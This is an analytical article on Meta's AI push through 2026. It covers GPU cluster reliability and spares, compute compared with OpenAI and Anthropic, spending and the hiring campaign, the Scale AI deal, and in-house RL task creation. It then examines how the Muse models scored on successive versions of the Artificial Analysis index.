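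In a set of Meta slides, *Sparing Strategies to Minimize Reliability Impact on Large Training Jobs*, Quirk, Lennie and Ardestani (2026) assume that a job saves its state every 250 seconds, takes 60 seconds to detect a fault and needs six minutes to restart. On average a fault falls halfway between two saves, so the job loses about nine minutes per fault. A job that loses nine minutes in every 28 is productive only about 68% of the time. For Muse Wonder to reach 85%, Meta must have used a smaller job, of roughly 47,000 GPUs, or recovered faster. One way to recover faster is to train several copies of the model in parallel, so that a fault stops only one of them. Meta does this, according to ServerNews' *Десятки тысяч ускорителей NVIDIA простаивают в суперкластере Meta, ожидая отказа рабочих чипов* (2026), a Russian summary of a story in The Register.

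The same story correctly reported that more than 11% of the GPUs in Prometheus had failed or were idle, but this figure reflects the design of the racks rather than a breakdown rate. Each rack has 72 GPUs, and eight of them (11.1%) are spares. When a GPU fails, a spare in the same rack takes over.

A cluster without spare GPUs in each rack would have to keep more whole racks in reserve. Quirk and colleagues compared the two approaches for a cluster of 73,728 GPUs. With eight spares per rack, Meta needed 1.4% of racks in reserve, against 8.6% without, and the 64 working GPUs in each rack could run faster on the power the idle ones did not use. The spares raised the cluster's useful output by about 2%, from the equivalent of 59,821 GPUs to 61,134. If Meta keeps the same arrangement, a cluster of a million GPUs will have about 889,000 working.

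ServerNews also gives an interruption rate that conflicts with Meta's. It says Meta cut interruptions from about 1,000 a day per 8,000 GPUs to about 11, which works out to one per 17,000 GPU hours, while Meta's figure is one per 47,000. The two figures may cover different periods or count different events. Meta's figure is in line with its past record. According to notes by the supercomputing specialist Glenn Lockwood, Meta's training of the largest Llama 3.1 model on about 16,000 GPUs was interrupted 466 times in 54 days, or once per 45,000 GPU hours. So Meta's reliability per GPU has hardly changed, and larger jobs stop more often because they use more GPUs.

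### Meta against OpenAI and Anthropic

The July 2025 report predicted that Meta's growth in training compute would rival OpenAI's. A year later, SemiAnalysis projected that Meta would have more AI compute than either OpenAI or Anthropic by the end of 2026. Much of that compute will run the recommendation systems that choose posts and advertisements, or will be used to generate advertisements. Kan and colleagues therefore made a more cautious comparison that assigned only certain large sites to Meta Superintelligence Labs. They still found the lab's training compute comparable with OpenAI's and Anthropic's through 2026 and 2027.

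Public data cannot confirm this, and the available figures look less favourable to Meta. Epoch AI estimated from OpenAI's disclosures that OpenAI had computing capacity equal to about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, and that Anthropic had significantly less. Prometheus had the equivalent of 770,000 in November 2026. Four smaller Meta sites in Epoch's mid-2026 data, in Texas, Minnesota, Indiana and Idaho, would bring the total to about 1.5 million. That is still below OpenAI's figure from about a year earlier, and OpenAI has grown since. But Epoch's list leaves out many older data centres and whatever Meta rents from cloud companies, so Meta's true total is higher.

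These totals include computing used for purposes other than training. OpenAI and Anthropic need a large share of their chips to serve paying customers, while Meta, whose models have fewer users, could give a larger share to research. Meta may well have caught up in training compute as a result, but only the companies know how they divide their chips.

### Spending, and selling the surplus

At the size Epoch projects, Prometheus and Hyperion would together cost about $117 billion, well over the $64–72 billion that Meta planned to invest across the whole company in 2025. Eliahou Ontiveros, Kan and Brookhart wrote in *Meta Compute* (2 July 2026) that Meta had contracted for more than 5 GW from landlords and cloud companies in six months, on top of what it was building itself. They expected its 2027 capital spending to be "shockingly high". Kan and colleagues added that Zuckerberg was willing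 to let Meta spend more cash than it brought in.

Meta might need another use for so much capacity if its models disappointed. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues forecast that it would soon rent some to other AI developers, most likely Anthropic. Musk's company was already renting clusters to Anthropic and Google at three to four times the usual price per megawatt, under contracts that either side could cancel at 90 days' notice. At about $50 billion a year per gigawatt, Meta would earn $10 billion a year from 200 MW, and the same notice period would let it take the chips back if its own researchers needed them. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues also believed that Meta was close to a deal to run Anthropic's Claude models in its own data centres, at first for its staff and perhaps later for customers.

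Epoch's records list only Meta as a user of its two main sites, Prometheus in October 2026 and Hyperion in November. The records do list Anthropic and the coding company Cursor as users of Colossus 2. Meta could still have rented out chips elsewhere. Kan and colleagues thought the terms of any sale would matter more than the sale itself. In their view, a short contract would keep Meta's options open, while a long one with no right to take the capacity back could be "a death sentence" for the superintelligence lab.

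## Did the new staff and data bring Meta to the frontier?

Meta got close to the frontier in the autumn of 2026, but the best current evidence puts it behind OpenAI and Anthropic. In mid-October its strongest model, Muse Wonder Full, was two points below the leader on the Intelligence Index, a score that the independent testing company Artificial Analysis calculates from a set of tests. Two weeks later Artificial Analysis replaced or revised more than half of the tests, and the gap grew to at least eight points.

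### The hiring campaign

Patel and colleagues put the typical offer to a researcher at $200 million over four years, about 100 times what the researcher's peers earned. They wrote that some senior people at OpenAI had turned down offers of $1 billion. Zuckerberg said many of the reported specifics were inaccurate, so the figures are best treated as rough.

Patel and colleagues called the idea behind these offers a "flywheel effect", in which famous researchers would give the lab credibility and so attract others. Zuckerberg could also promise recruits more computing power per researcher than any rival, an audience of more than two billion daily users, and a chance to build the best family of open-source models. Patel and colleagues thought even a refused offer could help Meta, because rivals had to pay more to keep their staff.

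Pay on this scale was small compared with the cost of the computers. According to Kan and colleagues, Meta had reportedly hired at least 14 researchers by the end of June 2025, mostly from OpenAI. If all 14 had accepted the typical offer, they would have cost Meta $700 million a year, or about 1% of its planned capital spending for 2025.

Meta kept attracting people. Zuckerberg reportedly tried to buy two AI start-ups, Thinking Machines and Safe Superintelligence (SSI), and both refused. He then hired Daniel Gross, SSI's chief executive, and later Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of Thinking Machines, along with three members of its founding team. Jason Wei, Hyung Won Chung and Zhiqing Sun came from OpenAI. In January 2026 Dina Powell McCormick, a former adviser to two US presidents, became Meta's president and vice chairman to help expand its computing capacity. This hiring is consistent with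 a flywheel, though the money alone could explain it.

Some staff left Meta. Three members of OpenAI's computing team joined in April 2026, and one had quit by early July over what Kan and colleagues called culture issues in the infrastructure organisation. Yann LeCun also left. Alexandr Wang, the most expensive recruit, was still running the lab in October 2026.

### What Meta got from Scale AI

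Wang joined Meta through the Scale AI deal. In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of the company, according to *Life After Llama*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. That is about five times what 14 researchers would have cost over four years at the typical pay SemiAnalysis reported.

Patel and colleagues disagreed with commentators who thought Zuckerberg had settled for Scale after failing to buy the other two start-ups. They argued that Llama 4's data problems gave Meta a reason to want a data company. Scale also had a research group, SEAL, that specialised in evaluating models, another area where Meta was weak. SEAL had helped create Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard set of questions that developers often use to compare reasoning models.

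In SemiAnalysis a year later, Kan and colleagues described the deal differently, putting "investment" in quotation marks and writing that Meta had spent the money "just to poach" Wang and the best of the SEAL team. They listed Mercor, Surge and Handshake as established suppliers of human-made training data, each with annual revenue above $1 billion, but left out Scale. This suggests that Scale had lost ground as a data supplier, although they gave no revenue figure for it. Meta's decision to make its own data in 2026 also suggests that its stake in Scale had not met its needs.

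The evidence on evaluation is slightly better. Meta later admitted to boosting Llama 4's benchmark scores with unreleased versions, according to Fortune (2026). It gave Artificial Analysis early access to its next model, so the firm could publish independent results at launch. This was a more honest way to release a model, whether or not the people from Scale were responsible.

### Training data made by Meta's own staff

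Reinforcement learning needs a large supply of tasks, and good ones are hard to write. A model learns nothing from a task that is too easy, or from one so hard that it never earns a reward, so the task's writer has to let the model attempt it many times and adjust the difficulty. According to Kan and colleagues, the start-up Mechanize pays software engineers more than $400,000 a year and expects one good task a week from each. The leading labs will pay more than $5,000 for a decent coding task.

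Experts who have to invent difficult tasks often come up with artificial ones. In an example Kan and colleagues took from GDPval, OpenAI's test of office work, the model has to draw up an itinerary from more than 1,000 words of detailed instructions. For a real assistant, the hard part would be finding that information in emails, text messages and websites.

Recordings of people at work avoid this problem because the tasks in them are real. They also make grading easier. Office work rarely has one right answer, so developers grade it with a rubric, a list of weighted criteria. A language model can draft most of the rubric from thousands of recordings of people doing nearly the same task. A person then reviews the draft and sets the weights.

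Meta therefore began to record its employees' screens, keystrokes and mouse movements. After staff objected, it strengthened the privacy protections and let them pause the tracker for 30 minutes. Kan and colleagues called these "very minor concessions" and admired Meta for pressing on, but they were judging the value of the data rather than employees' experience of being tracked.

In late May 2026, during a round of layoffs and restructuring, Meta also assigned about 3,000 engineers, including 70% of its new graduates, to build RL tasks and environments full-time. For comparison, Mercor logged about 2.5 million hours of expert work in the second quarter, equivalent to about 4,800 full-time people. If each Meta engineer matched Mechanize's rate of one task a week, the group would make about 150,000 tasks a year, worth around $750 million at $5,000 each. That estimate is probably too high,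 because Mechanize hires people specifically for this work, while Meta reassigned people from other work.

### From Muse Spark to Muse Wonder

The new lab's first model, Muse Spark, came out on 8 April 2026, a year after Llama 4. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark* (2026) gave it 52 on the index, behind only Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It did well on reasoning, scoring 39.9% on Humanity's Last Exam, compared with 41.6% for GPT-5.4 and 44.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Its weakness was agentic work, in which a model uses tools to complete multi-step tasks.

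Kan and colleagues were less impressed, writing that Muse Spark trailed two open-weight Chinese models from about the same time, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6, on most benchmarks. By that measure Meta had gone backwards since 2024, when Llama 3 was the best open model. But they thought the rate of improvement mattered more than the starting point, and Meta was improving quickly. On the same version of the index, Muse Spark 1.1 scored 53 in July, Muse Spark 1.2 scored 57 in August and Muse Spark 1.3 scored 61 on 2 September.

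A stronger setting of Muse Spark 1.3, available only to Meta's partners, scored 62. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.3* (2026) ranked it behind only Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, at 66, and Claude Opus 5, at 63. The public version cost $0.55 per index task, less than any other model that scored 59 or more.

Most of the improvement from 1.2 to 1.3 came in agentic tasks and science. Tau3-Bench Banking contributed the most of any test, with the public version's score rising from 35% to 47%. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave this test 14% of the total weight in June, and at that weight it accounted for about 1.7 points of the model's four-point gain. One would expect better agentic scores if the 3,000 engineers' tasks were helping. But Meta had started that work only three months earlier and was also adding researchers and computing power, so one cannot tell from the scores which of these made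 the difference.

Muse Wonder and the more capable Muse Wonder Full followed on 12 October. Zuckerberg called Wonder a much larger class of models "that brings us to the frontier" (The Straits Times, *Meta says its new AI models on par with OpenAI, Anthropic*, 2026). Wang told Axios that the models were "true frontier models" (Fried, *Meta unveils new frontier-class AI models to compete with OpenAI, Anthropic*, 2026).

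### Why the scores fell

Artificial Analysis changes its index often, because models soon score too well on a test for it to separate them. Artificial Analysis' *AI Model & API Providers Analysis* dates version 4.3 of the index to 7 September, five days after the release of Muse Spark 1.3. Version 4.3 dropped the banking test, on which the partners' version of Muse Spark 1.3 had scored highest, and adopted a much harder edition of Terminal-Bench, a test of work at a computer's command line. The partners' version had scored 86% on the old edition. It scored 33% on the new one, according to Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.3 (max) vs. Claude Sonnet 5 (Adaptive Reasoning, High Effort)*, and its total index score fell from 62 to 48, although the model had not changed.

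Scores therefore cannot be compared across versions, but how far a model trails the leader within each version can be.

Chen (2026), in *Meta Muse Wonder Full Ties Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AI*, reported that Muse Wonder Full scored 56 on the October version. Only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, with 58. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 53, and the standard Muse Wonder scored 52.

Version 5 followed on 27 October. Artificial Analysis (2026) took 60% of the new index from tests with private questions or held-out answers, which developers cannot train on, even by accident. Claude Opus 5.5 still led with 58, and GPT-6 Astra rose to second with 57. Muse Wonder scored 44 (Artificial Analysis, *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36*, 2026). The version 5 announcement gives no total for Muse Wonder Full, but the top five models all came from Anthropic and OpenAI, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon was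 next with 50, so Muse Wonder Full must have scored 50 or less.

| Index version | Meta model | Score | Leader at the time | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early September 2026 | Muse Spark 1.3 (partners' version) | 62 | Claude Fable 5.1, 66 | 4 |
| October 2026 | Muse Wonder | 52 | Claude Opus 5.5, 58 | 6 |
| October 2026 | Muse Wonder Full | 56 | Claude Opus 5.5, 58 | 2 |
| Version 5, late October | Muse Wonder | 44 | Claude Opus 5.5, 58 | 14 |
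| Version 5, late October | Muse Wonder Full | 50 or less | Claude Opus 5.5, 58 | 8 or more |

### Did Meta catch up, or only on familiar tests?

Meta's supporters can point to three successive versions of Muse Spark that each gained ground, and to a larger model that came within two points of first place. Even on version 5, Muse Wonder Full had the best score of any model on GDP.pdf, with 33%, and Muse Wonder tied GPT-6 Astra on AutomationBench-AA. But each of these tests counts for only 5% of the index.

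The less flattering explanation is that Meta's models do better on well-known public tests than on work they have not seen. The most telling comparison is with GPT-6 Astra, whose gap to Claude Opus 5.5 shrank from five points to one on the harder tests, while Muse Wonder's grew from six to 14. If harder tests simply spread all the models out, GPT-6 Astra should have fallen further behind too. A model that was three points behind Muse Wonder Full in mid-October was at least seven points ahead of it by the end of the month.

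This could happen without Meta cheating. Kan and colleagues note that a good benchmark and a good RL environment are roughly the same thing, a task with a way to check the answer. A company that makes tasks in bulk and judges its progress by public benchmarks may end up making tasks that resemble them. *Life After Llama* notes that critics previously accused Meta of training Llama 4 on data that contained benchmark answers.

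But besides changing the secrecy of the questions, version 5 gives a quarter of the weight to science and drops three older tests. Meta's models may be weaker in the subjects that now count for more. The gap between the leader and the best open-weight model also widened from three points to 12, so Meta was not the only developer to fall further behind. Comparing public and private questions from the same test would better isolate the effect of secrecy.

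Muse Ember, a small, cheap model that Meta had released by 9 November, is the newest in the family. Its results show how hard it is to separate the two explanations. It scored 36 on version 5, the same as Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5, at a third of the cost per task. It beat Haiku on Terminal-Bench, 40.9% to 32.8%, but lost to it on FrontierCode 2.0, a private coding test, 27.2% to 34.9%. One would expect this pattern from a model that does worse on unseen work, but FrontierCode also marks differently. It grades attempts on whether the person in charge of a software project would accept the change, and an attempt that fails any essential check scores zero.

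Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) plots each model's average score on the kinds of task Meta had concentrated on in training against its score on other kinds. Muse Wonder Full did better on the other tasks than the trend for Muse Spark 1.3 would predict, which suggests that the larger model's abilities carry over more widely. But Meta chose both sets of tasks and compared only its own models, so the result cannot show that Muse Wonder Full's abilities carry over as well as those of Claude or GPT-6.

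On balance, Meta had a real success that fell short of its claims. It went from the failure of Llama 4 to models that compete with Google's, and Patel and colleagues were right that the new staff would help close the gap in reasoning. They were too optimistic about the timing if Meta hoped to match its rivals by the end of 2025, as Ontiveros said that July. In July 2026 Kan and colleagues thought Meta might overtake Google within six months, but did not expect it to match OpenAI or Anthropic before the end of the year even if all went well. By the end of October it had not overtaken Google or matched either of the other two. Muse Wonder was also expensive for its ability. It cost $6.95 per task on version 5, while OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scored 55 for $1.27.

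### The promise of open models

Recruits who joined Meta to build the best open-source models ended up working mainly on closed ones. Muse Spark was the first Meta model released without open weights. Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (10 August 2026) reported that Meta had partly returned to open weights. It had released an open model called Muse Glimmer and promised to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 within a few weeks.

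It took about nine. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) shows that Muse Spark Open is Muse Spark 1.2 under another name. When it came out on 15 October, Meta was already selling two stronger closed models, Muse Spark 1.3 and Muse Wonder. Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters, of which 42 billion are active at a time, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). It can run on two high-end Apple desktop computers. The licence is free for many developers but limits commercial use, so the model is less open than "open source" usually implies.

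Meta's title covered only "US" models "to date". When Artificial Analysis published version 5 twelve days later, it named two Chinese models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3, as the best with weights available to download. Meta had not won back the open-weight lead it lost to DeepSeek.

Wang told Axios that Meta was "still committed to open source", but the company would not say whether it would open any of the Wonder models. Kitson (2026) writes in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* that Meta wants to keep Muse Wonder proprietary.

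Meta said it had strengthened Muse Wonder's safeguards against cyber and biological misuse and its protections for personal information. According to Fried, the company planned to publish a model card with some details on launch day and a fuller report later. In its report on an earlier model, Muse Spark Contemplating, Meta had written that tests without safeguards could not rule out "high risk" in chemistry and biology, and that the remaining risk was "moderate or lower" with safeguards in place.
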